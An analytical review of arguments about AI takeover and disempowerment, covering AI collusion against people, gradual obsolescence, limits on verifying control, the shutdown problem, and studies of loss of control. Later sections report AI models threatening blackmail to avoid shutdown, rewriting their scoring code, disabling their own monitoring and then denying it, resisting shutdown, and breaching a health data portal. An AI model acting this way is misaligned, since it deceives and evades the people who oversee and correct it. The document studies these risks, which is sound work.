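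These relationships depend on conditions that might not hold between people and AI. People have good reason to look after bees because nothing else pollinates crops so cheaply, but AI might be able to replace human work at very little cost. The researcher Katja Grace, whom Assadi cites, argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate, and that if they could, ants might clean our pipes. AI can talk to people, but people would still need to offer something that machines couldn't provide more cheaply.

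Avoidance works when there is somewhere else to go, but AI systems may want the same land and energy as people. Indifference is safe only if the stronger side's projects happen to spare the weaker side, and people have wiped out many rainforest species without having anything against them. Counting the species that live alongside us today is also misleading, because it leaves out those that have gone extinct, such as the dodo.

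Historical rivalries are closer parallels because the rivals could negotiate. European powers repeatedly fought one another, yet they still divided most of Africa among themselves. Siam, however, lay between British and French colonies and stayed independent, partly because each empire preferred a buffer to a shared border. Conquest also wasn't always total, as some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. Rivalry between strong powers has sometimes protected weaker groups, but mostly when those groups occupied a useful position.

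### Whether AI systems would side with one another

Some people hope to use the rivalry by having AI systems supervise one another. They reason that misaligned systems have no loyalty to each other and that people choose the conditions in which the systems run, so people could arrange for them to betray each other instead of us. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes this argument and rejects it. Systems with no loyalty to each other could still ally against people if they all gained by it.

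AI systems might also find it easier to make deals with each other than with us. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* notes that the checks and balances of the US constitution depend on politicians having only a limited ability to collude. AI systems might exchange complex ideas without putting them into words, and negotiate in seconds. The post compares people to cats, which are very good at getting humans to feed them and take them to the vet, but can't influence how humans cooperate to have them spayed.

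People could lose out even if AI systems never conspire against them. The systems might compete fiercely and settle their disputes under fair rules without ever counting people as a party. Carlsmith noted that chimpanzees are in that position with humans, and the blog post adds that a better balance of power among humans wouldn't help chimpanzees much.

The post summarises ways to make collusion harder suggested by Drexler, who proposed building AI as a set of limited services. Several different systems propose answers, and a variety of others look for faults in them. Each system gets only the information it needs for the job and remembers nothing afterwards. A plot would fail if any one critic exposed it, and the systems would have little opportunity to plan one. The post estimates a 50% chance that these ideas would buy enough time to find something more stable, but expresses doubt that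 typical developers will accept the extra cost unless they are worried about collusion.

Drexler's method also needs critics that can understand what they check. *Could a company overpower nations* warns that if one company's AI became far better than all others, people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

### What competition selects for

Rivalry may also change the AI systems themselves. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will favour systems that pursue their own interests with little regard for people. Natural selection requires only that the members of a population vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. AI systems meet these conditions because companies adapt them to different uses, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. In one example, most companies tell their AI not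 to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it does slightly better and other companies copy it.

A small advantage can be enough for ruthless systems to spread through a population. If they start as 1% of it and their numbers grow 5% relative to the others in each generation, they will make up half of it after about 94 generations. That would take nearly eight years with a new generation every month, but about three months with one every day.

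As long as people decide which systems to copy, they can select for good behaviour. Waymo did better than its less careful rivals, and a company whose AI cheats its customers may lose them. But this works only for faults that people can detect. Hendrycks points out that societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without getting rid of either, because many people behave badly only when they expect to get away with it. Capable AI could likewise misbehave only when it expects to go undetected.

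He also doubts that the usual sources of cooperation would extend to people. Animals and humans tend to help their close relatives and those who can return the favour. AI systems far more capable than people would get little in return for helping them, and would have much more in common with one another. This is a problem for the view that many systems are safer than one, which requires AI systems to cooperate well enough to avoid ruinous wars, but not so well that they combine against people or leave them out.

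Hendrycks suggests several remedies, including regulation and an artificial conscience that blocks an AI's harmful actions. He also proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of cooperative AI systems that would stop others from exploiting anyone. To work, the coalition would have to be stronger than any system it policed, and people would depend on its goals much as they would depend on a singleton's.

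## The view that people become obsolete without a fight

People could become obsolete even if nobody attacked anyone. Companies, governments and ordinary people would give work to machines because the machines did it better, until nothing important depended on people any more. Aligning each AI system with its owner would not prevent this, because the owners themselves would be choosing to use the machines.

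### Early versions of the idea

The roboticist Hans Moravec described such a future decades ago. He wrote in his book *Mind Children* that once machines could carry on our culture without us, "our DNA will find itself out of a job". According to a collection of predictions kept by Elon University, he predicted in 1995 that by 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he proposed to Blair a pension for everyone, funded by taxes on companies, with the retirement age falling in stages until it reached birth.

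Moravec's later book *Robot* includes a harsher possibility. When a land bridge joined North and South America, northern mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years because they were slightly more efficient. Moravec argued that robot companies in a completely free market would compete for matter, energy and space, and incidentally push prices beyond what people could afford. He thought governments could prevent this for a long time by taxing the robots' output.

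Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, brought these ideas to a wide audience. Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted Moravec and a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage. In it, Kaczynski wrote that people might let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". If people kept control, a tiny elite would run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work. A cruel elite might kill everyone else, while a kind one would keep them healthy and busy with hobbies, much like domestic animals.

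When Joy asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about people merging with robots, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that we would get used to them. He seemed at peace with this. But people who get used to each change can lose a great deal without objecting.

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom argued that competition alone could remove what people value, even as technology advanced and wealth grew. He imagined people copying their minds into software and then replacing parts of those minds with more efficient standard modules. The most productive of the resulting minds might no longer be conscious, which would leave a thriving economy with nobody to enjoy it. Or the minds might stay conscious but give up humour, love, play and art because these took time away from work.

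This could happen without anyone becoming poorer. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything it can, and its wealth grows by 5% a year. The other spends a little on music and parties, and its wealth grows by 4%. After 100 years the second group is about 50 times richer than it was, but its share of all wealth has fallen from 50% to 28%. After 500 years its share is below 1%. Bostrom thought that in some conditions the only remedy would be worldwide coordination to change which traits succeed. That would probably require a singleton, and relying on one would be dangerous.

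### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this kind of reasoning to today's institutions. They start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these institutions depend on people to do the work and the thinking. This second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

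A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work instead, people will need another source of income to remain customers. Companies that require human approval for every decision will be slower than their rivals, so they will be under pressure to stop requiring it. Expecting automation can also make it harder to avoid. A firm that expects to automate its accounting in five years has little reason to train accountants, and students have little reason to become accountants, so there may be few people left who could do the job by the time the software arrives.

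Eventually, companies run by AI might trade mainly with one another. A mining company could sell metal to a chip maker, which sells chips to a data centre, which designs better mines. Such a loop could grow very large without any company in it needing to sell food to people. The researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, call it a "production web".

Culture has depended on people because ideas could spread only through human minds, so an idea that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. AI removes that limit because it can write, remember and pass on ideas itself. An early and fairly harmless example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text went into the training data of later models. Unrelated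 models from other companies could then produce the same personality with a few lines of prompting.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

States have needed their citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff government offices. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this need helped make governments more responsive. A government that wants skilled workers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights.

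Suppose a democracy gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's earnings. If half the workers went on strike, the government would lose 40% of its revenue, so it has good reason to listen to them. Twenty years later, taxes on AI companies provide almost all the revenue, and taxes on people's earnings provide only 5%. The same strike would then cost the government 2.5% of its revenue, and the trains would keep running without the strikers.

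Meanwhile, the country has automated its army because its neighbours were automating theirs. If an illegal order to fire on protesters requires 100 people, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing, there is a 63% chance that at least one will refuse. If machines do most of the work and the order requires only five people, the chance falls to 5%. AI can also help the police predict a protest and break it up before it grows.

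Ministers in this country still make the decisions, but they ask AI to draft the laws and explain them. Each AI system does what its owner asks throughout, but the rules eventually become so complicated that citizens can't follow them without an AI of their own. Elections continue until one year the government postpones one. People object, but they have little left to withhold that the government needs.

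The best historical parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states tend to be less answerable to their citizens. The parallel is suggestive but not conclusive, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners are also a difficult case for the argument. Most have stopped working and they don't serve in armies, yet many democracies treat them well because they vote. One answer is that their votes count because officials, soldiers and working relatives would defend the result. Nobody has seen an election system survive without that support, so it is hard to know how well one would hold up.

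### How one loss leads to another

People may not be able to rely on one institution to correct another, such as the state to protect them from the market, because each can influence the other. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes, and AI companies would have similar reasons to do so.

Fixing the problem in one area can move it to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on the government for their livelihood while it hardly depends on them. If officials regulate AI-made media to protect culture, they gain more power over what people hear. If voters get more direct power over the state, whoever can manipulate opinion gains more power too.

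Countries also compete, and one that kept people in charge might fall behind those that did not. The strongest countries could then be the ones where people had the least say. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major decisions companies leave to AI, limiting what AI may own, and building AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They think limits would mostly delay the process, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

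Critch made a much more definite forecast in 2024, putting the chance at 50% that people would gradually hand the Earth over to AI in a way that led to human extinction, for example through pollution or the loss of resources. The argument about institutions gives reasons to worry about that, but it doesn't support such a precise number, and people can lose most of their influence and still survive.

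### When small harms add up to a collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk. In the second type, many smaller harms from different AI systems weaken society over a long period, until a shock that it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kulveit and colleagues instead describe a world that keeps working but no longer serves people.

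Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes needed for an adequate basic income. Fake videos have left people unsure what to believe, governments watch almost everyone, and hackers can get in through household devices such as refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

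This scenario does include an attack, but the attackers don't have to be strong enough to defeat humanity if they strike when everything else is already fragile.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. As regulation loosened over several decades, banks kept less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its trouble did not lead to stricter rules, and the system looked sound until reserves were too low everywhere. If the damage from AI also stays hidden until the final shock, there may be no earlier accident that frightens people into banning dangerous AI, a hope that Cappelen and colleagues discuss. Vredenburgh suggests looking for weaknesses deliberately, as central banks do when they test how banks would cope with a sudden crisis.

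One objection to Kasirzadeh's scenario is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but the world recovered from it. A collapse is an existential risk only if it is both global and permanent, and her scenario makes a global collapse much easier to believe than a permanent one.

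### Whether people would let it happen

Both accounts have been criticised for treating people as too passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that could slow or reverse the process. Workers, voters and governments watch what is happening, form opinions and organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers.

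People's expectations can also change what happens. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A prediction can also make itself false, as when a warning that AI will make people powerless leads them to restrict it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval in which the expectation of a technological breakthrough affects society so strongly that it redirects the technology, possibly before the breakthrough arrives.

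He expects societies to take different paths. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy, and the United States mostly leaves companies to decide. People within each country may also divide between those whose jobs depend on AI and those it has displaced. Personal attachment could strengthen either camp. In a 2026 experiment he cites, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grow up with such companions might defend them or come to resent machines that tell them what to do.

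The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots and temporary recoveries during the decline. Kulveit and colleagues discuss ways to resist and reasons resistance might fail. Governments could use AI to stop unrest before it spread, and companies or countries that held back would lose ground to those that didn't. But Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is only one possibility among many.

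Defenders of the gradual view can also reply that resistance needs leverage. Striking writers can stop a film only while the studio needs writers. The Luddites had little lasting effect even though their employers still needed workers, and people whom nobody needed would be in a weaker position. So opposition is most likely to succeed early, when the losses are still small and the benefits of AI are easy to see. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual path for years before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power. His argument makes a quiet loss of influence less likely, but the alternative he describes could be a violent struggle among people, which those resisting might also lose.

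### Whether honest AI advisers would help

Another objection assumes that AI is aligned. People with capable and honest AI advisers could ask whether a policy would leave them powerless in thirty years. The advisers would warn them if so, and might help them agree on something better. It seems odd that people with such advice would end up in a future that nearly all of them would reject.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that people can notice a problem and still be unable to stop it. Suppose there are 100 countries, and each gains 5 units of wealth or security by leaving its main decisions to AI. Each country that does so also reduces human influence by 0.1 units in every country, including itself. If all of them do it, each gains 5 and loses 10. But any one country is 4.9 units better off doing it, whatever the others do, so an honest adviser that cared only about its own country would recommend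 it.

If the same adviser were asked how all 100 could do better, it would propose a treaty. AI could help negotiate the treaty and catch cheating, so good advice would matter if governments wanted an agreement. But companies and governments would own the most powerful advisers, and some owners would gain from everyone else's loss of influence.

The way people frame the decision matters too. Vredenburgh points out that even a cautious regulator may approve a long series of small risks. If each new use of AI adds a 0.05% chance of disaster, the risk seems reasonable in exchange for a better hospital or a cheaper train service. After 1,000 such decisions, though, the combined chance is about 39%. An adviser that judged each proposal separately would make the same mistake as a person, so somebody has to assess the combined risk of the whole series.

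This objection is probably stronger than supporters of the gradual view acknowledge. Many past failures to cooperate came from poor information and slow bargaining, and aligned AI could help with both. It would help most if people used it this way while they still had enough power to enforce their agreements.

### Being unnecessary and being badly off

People can live well even when the economy doesn't need them. Young children contribute nothing to the economy, yet most are well cared for because the adults around them love them. Becoming obsolete would therefore mean losing power, but people's lives could still be good or bad.

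Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be healthier and richer than ever but have less and less influence over what happens. The paper's cultural example is Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many of their artists produce and share more work than before, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In the absolute kind, people struggle to meet basic needs in a world that is rich by official measures. AI systems outbid them for land and energy, so food and housing become unaffordable, although entertainment might cost almost nothing.

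Absolute disempowerment is a catastrophe, and Vredenburgh would count it as an existential one if lives became bad enough, even if nobody died. Relative disempowerment is harder to judge. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward its own ends. Others might call it retirement, and The Futurist (1999) summarised Moravec's forecast as a long and idyllic one, in which people might live like pets or animals in a nature preserve. That might satisfy someone who mainly wants comfort and company, but not someone who wants a say in the future. Both would also face a practical risk, because people who have lost their influence can't do much if their keepers later become less generous.

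Some people, including Moravec, welcome the prospect that AI will eventually replace humanity. He called intelligent machines "children of our minds", according to the publisher's synopsis of *Robot* at the bookseller Blackwell's, and thought we should want them to outdo us. Parents don't usually consider it a tragedy when their children surpass them, and humanity's distant descendants would differ greatly from us in any case. If what matters is that there are minds that learn, create and enjoy their lives, it may not matter much whether those minds are biological. On that view, humans should not insist on staying in charge forever.

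The comparison depends on what the successors are like. Moravec expected them to share our goals and values, but if they are selected through competition, they will be whatever works best. In Bostrom's economy without consciousness, there would be nobody to be proud of. How the change comes about also matters. Happy machines would not make up for the people priced out of food and homes, and a few companies have no right to decide for everyone that humanity should step aside. Moravec wanted people to have a comfortable retirement first, but that would depend on governments continuing to tax robot companies to support people they no longer needed.

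## Whether control weakens as capability grows

People who expect lasting control of AI and people who expect a takeover disagree about how control will change as AI systems improve. Three claims are easy to confuse: that AI systems sometimes escape or resist control, that they do so more as they become more capable, and that people will eventually be unable to recover. Most of the theory is instead about whether anyone could guarantee control in advance.

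### Why permanent control has no guarantee

Yampolskiy argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself, because a method that worked there should also work in easier cases. But control could fail in the hardest case and still succeed in easier ones, and he accepts that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

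In a later version of the argument, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he tries to prove that none of his four kinds of control can guarantee people both safety and control. Explicit control fails because no machine can obey the order to disobey. For delegated control, he considers an AI that does what people would want if they were wiser. Such an AI has little to teach us if it shares our values, and if it doesn't, it must either impose its values on us or change us until we agree. The two kinds between explicit and delegated control trade some safety for some control.

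The paradox of the order "Disobey me" is sound but narrow, since a car that can't obey it can still stop whenever a passenger tells it to. The argument about delegated control is weaker, because a doctor may know better than her patient and still let him refuse treatment. A lack of certainty also doesn't show how large the risk is, since 50% and 99.9999% safety both fall short of 100%. Yampolskiy answers that partial safety isn't good enough when extinction is possible.

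His case is strongest for a system that never stops changing. In a 2024 remark quoted in *Designing for perpetual control*, he compared the hope that every new version will be as safe as the last to a perpetual motion machine. Suppose the nth update has a probability εₙ of ending human control. The chance that control survives every update is:

(1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂) × (1 − ε₃) × …

If the risk of losing control at each update never falls, control will almost certainly end eventually. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves with each update, control has about a 98% chance of lasting forever. Permanent control therefore depends on whether the risk falls fast enough as systems improve, which is disputed. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, once wrote that an impossibility proof would have to show that no AI could keep the cumulative risk low through many rounds of changing itself, but Yampolskiy's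 proofs don't show this.

### What a gatekeeper can check

Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a more exact result in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. A program counts as safe if it never performs some forbidden action, such as opening a locked safe. No rulebook can approve every safe program and no unsafe one, with evidence for each approval that a machine can check in a finite time.

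This is because, for any computation, someone could write a program that runs it and then opens the safe if it finishes. The program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A complete rulebook could therefore confirm that a computation runs forever whenever it does. By running a computation and waiting, anyone can confirm that it finishes if it does. Together, the two methods would settle whether any given computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

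A gatekeeper who watches a program will eventually catch any violation, but there are some safe programs that the gatekeeper can never confirm are safe, no matter how long it watches.

In practice there are ways around this. A gatekeeper can check what a program does in its first hour, although the check may take as long as running it. Or the gatekeeper can approve only programs with no loops and no forbidden operation, which blocks every unsafe program but also rejects many harmless ones. When Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were rare. They are certain to exist only when someone writes a program to defeat a particular gatekeeper.

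The theorem holds however capable whoever writes the programs is, so by itself it gives no reason to expect control to weaken as capability grows. But a more capable AI that wanted to get past the gatekeeper would be better at writing the hard cases.

Real computers are finite, so in principle somebody could check every case. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) separates what no procedure can decide from what would take too much computing, and puts the safety of a fixed, finite system in the second group. An input of only 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible values, too many to check one by one. But this is the worst case, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

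AI can also do harm while under perfect control, if the wrong person uses it. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that gives advice without knowing whether a defender or an attacker will receive it. They assume that one side's gain is the other's loss, and that the attacker can work out anything the defender can. They prove that any advice that always shows the defender her best strategy will also always show the attacker his. Once he knows her best strategy, he can find his own by solving linear equations.

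In a simpler example, two people each search one of two places for treasure, and they share it if they both pick the right one. Without advice, each gets half the treasure on average. If the AI tells only the defender where it is, she gets three quarters. If it tells both, she gets half again. The proof assumes that the AI can't tell its users apart, so a company can avoid the result by vetting them. The result concerns misuse, not whether an AI would escape control.

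### Whether an AI would let people switch it off

The shutdown problem is to design an AI that switches off when people ask, doesn't try to stop them from asking, and otherwise does its job well. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) asks how hard this would be when an AI that kept running would cause an existential catastrophe. He finds that the standard arguments for expecting difficulty, two of which are theorems, need extra assumptions that nobody has adequately defended.

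The philosopher Elliott Thornley considered an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or press the button. He assumed that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and has no objection to tampering with the button in itself. He proved that this agent will try to prevent a press whenever it prefers the expected results of running to those of being shut down. Suppose running is worth 10 to the agent, being off is worth 0, and tampering cuts the chance of a press from 10% to 5%. The agent will tamper, because doing so raises its expected value from 9 to 9.5.

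Thorstad replies that this ignores how a request to stop can change what the agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, asking an AI to stop gives it evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the request convinces the agent that running carries a 2% chance of a catastrophe, which it values at −1,000. Running is now worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000, or −10.2, so the agent would rather be off.

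The reply works only if the agent thinks a catastrophe would be bad. An agent that didn't care what happened to people would still give running a value close to 10, and would still tamper. Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't show AI will be this indifferent, but he doesn't rule that out.

The AI researchers Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved the other theorem, about an agent in a situation it never met in training. They assumed that the agent was equally likely to have learned any set of values that would have made it perform perfectly in training. If the agent is patient enough, swapping two values in a set that favours shutdown in the new situation gives another set that fits the training just as well but favours staying on. If each set that favours shutdown has nine such alternatives, the chance that the agent accepts shutdown is at most 10%.

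Thorstad accepts the mathematics but finds the assumption implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because she has never seen one, and current models also apply what they have learned to new cases. No one knows how well they would do so during a catastrophe, and their training may include few examples of urgent requests to shut down. Both theorems are correct, but they matter for practical control only if their assumptions describe real systems.

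Attempts to solve the problem can reduce how much an AI achieves. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference about how long they run. In small grid games, the agents collected coins efficiently but chose more or less at random between a short game and a long one. If the long game offers 100 coins and the short one offers 2, such an agent collects 51 on average, about half of what it could have collected. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax. The loss grows with what the agent could have done in the extra time, so companies might be able to keep control of very capable AI but decide that they would lose too much by doing so.

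### Failures that have already happened

In an October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues assessed the strength of the evidence for active loss of control. They chose 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape control. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each experiment measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and produced results that would apply outside the laboratory. They rated a study as speculative if it clearly failed on any of these criteria, as weak evidence if it mostly raised cautions, and as strong evidence if it mostly passed. The table gives their verdicts and shows how stricter or more generous scoring would change them.

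| Property | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself) | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning a goal that matches the intended one only in training) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
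| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people score it) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

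Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and isn't an estimate of the risk. No study provided strong evidence that models had any of the properties. One provided strong evidence against one of them, situational awareness, because the models failed its tests.

The experiments are hard to interpret. In one, Claude 4 read invented emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. The testers had set up the scenario so that the model could preserve its goal only by doing harm, so it may have been solving the puzzle they set rather than protecting itself. In another, researchers trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at, and some models then rewrote the code that scored them. They did this less than 1% of the time,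 but further training against cheating did not eliminate it.

The review covers models released up to mid-2025, which are far less capable than those of late 2026, and it leaves out passive loss of control. Uuk and colleagues chose the studies partly for their influence, which probably favours dramatic results. They also point out that nobody can responsibly release a dangerous model to test whether it escapes. Experiments may therefore never provide realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities.

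Some evidence has come from accidents. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

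On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

These cases show that failures occur, but not that the agents were seeking power. An agent that oversteps its limits only to finish a task has still escaped control, at least under a broad definition such as that of Chin and colleagues.

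### Whether failures grow with capability

One experiment that Thorstad discusses seems to show more capable models resisting shutdown more often. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials.

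An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the testers told the model that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three models by explaining how to comply and, separately, by explaining the reason for the shutdown.

The more capable models may have had a stronger tendency to resist, or they may just have been better at finishing the work they were given. The effect of clearer instructions fits the second explanation, though Grok 4 needed a very blunt instruction. The 13 models also differed in much more than capability, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether resistance grows with capability.

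Counts of published incidents don't help much either in judging whether control is weakening. Suppose a company's agents cause 10 incidents in a million tasks one year and 40 incidents in 10 million tasks the next. The number of incidents has quadrupled, but the rate has fallen by 60%. Total harm could still be greater, especially if each incident did more damage. The published count also depends on what the company looks for and chooses to disclose.

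To measure the trend, researchers would have to give successive models the same tasks, permissions and monitoring, then record how often each one evades control and how much damage it does. As Carlsmith warned, a more capable model may also be better at avoiding detection. Testers could estimate how many failures they miss by planting known ones among the model's work. If the monitors catch 60% of the planted failures and find 12 real ones, there were probably about 20 real ones. That estimate would be too low if real failures were harder to spot than planted ones, but a steady fall in the share of planted failures caught would itself be a sign of weakening control. Until researchers make these measurements, the claim that failures grow with capability is plausible but unproven.

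### A simulation of intelligence, knowledge and access

What an AI can reach may matter more than how intelligent it is. Luuk (2026) argues this with a simulation in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He uses "control" to mean the actions open to an AI, so "access" is a clearer word here. He assumes the AI will misuse its abilities and asks how quickly it could acquire them.

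The simulated agent tests hypotheses, some of which lead to useful discoveries that open up further hypotheses. Its intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses would be productive, the chance that it picks a productive one is:

β + (1 − β) × r

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If 5% of the hypotheses are productive, the superintelligent agent succeeds 90.5% of the time and the ordinary one 14.5%, so the superintelligent agent is about six times as fast. This advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, approaching a limit of nine times as fast.

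Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times each at five levels of intelligence. The table shows the average time the two agents took to make every discovery open to them. In the scenarios with delays, ten key hypotheses take extra time because they need authorisation.

| Scenario | Known at start | Useless hypotheses added per real one | Time per test | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed advantage |
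|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8× |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5× |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6× |
| Digital with delays | 10% | 9 | 1 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8× |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9× |
| Physical with delays | 10% | 9 | 100 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5× |

The superintelligent agent took about 93 times as long in the physical scenario as in the digital one, mainly because each test took 100 times as long. In the digital scenario, delays cut its advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that restricting what AI can access and know is more important than limiting its intelligence, except in purely digital settings, where an AI could run its tests and gain access very quickly.

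Much of this follows from the assumptions. Since β can't exceed 1, no agent, however intelligent, can be more than ten times as fast as one with a β of 0.1. A real superintelligence might devise one experiment that settles many questions, or build an instrument that makes later tests much faster. Luuk acknowledges that his simulation leaves out faster testing of this kind.

The simulated agent always waits for authorisation and can't deceive the official or find another way in, so the simulation can't show whether barriers would hold against more capable AI. The claim that delays slow superintelligence the most is true only in relative terms. In the digital scenario, the superintelligent agent loses 41 units of time to delays, while the ordinary agent loses 56.

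The case for restricting knowledge is weaker still. Luuk writes that starting with less knowledge slows even superintelligent agents. Yet the agent finished sooner in the digital scenario, where it began with 10% of the knowledge, than in either scenario where it began with 70%, though those scenarios also differ in other ways. When Luuk changed only the starting knowledge, agents with less of it did take longer, but they also ended up with different levels of achievement. The simulation does illustrate the more modest point that intelligence can't shorten a wait if the barrier holds.

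### When people cannot regain control

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher starts from the definition of loss of control in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and treats the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery as fundamental. People need a plan for responding when recovery is costly, but when it is impossible, no response will work and they can only prepare beforehand to prevent the situation.

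He describes a response in two steps. The first is containment, which cuts the AI off from what it needs, which may include data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. The second is to remove the threat before restoring these services, since the AI could otherwise start again from a dormant copy. In mild cases, it may be enough to isolate a few machines. In the worst, governments might have to shut down power grids and accept catastrophic harm to avoid extinction. Recovery therefore depends on society as well as on the AI, because a country with food reserves and backup power can get through a much larger shutdown.

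Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial cases, in which an AI works against people, from accidental ones. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading. Circuit breakers suit fast failures, such as AI systems competing for resources faster than people can follow. But he counts gradual disempowerment as accidental too, and a circuit breaker would do little to help a society that no longer knew how to run its hospitals without AI.

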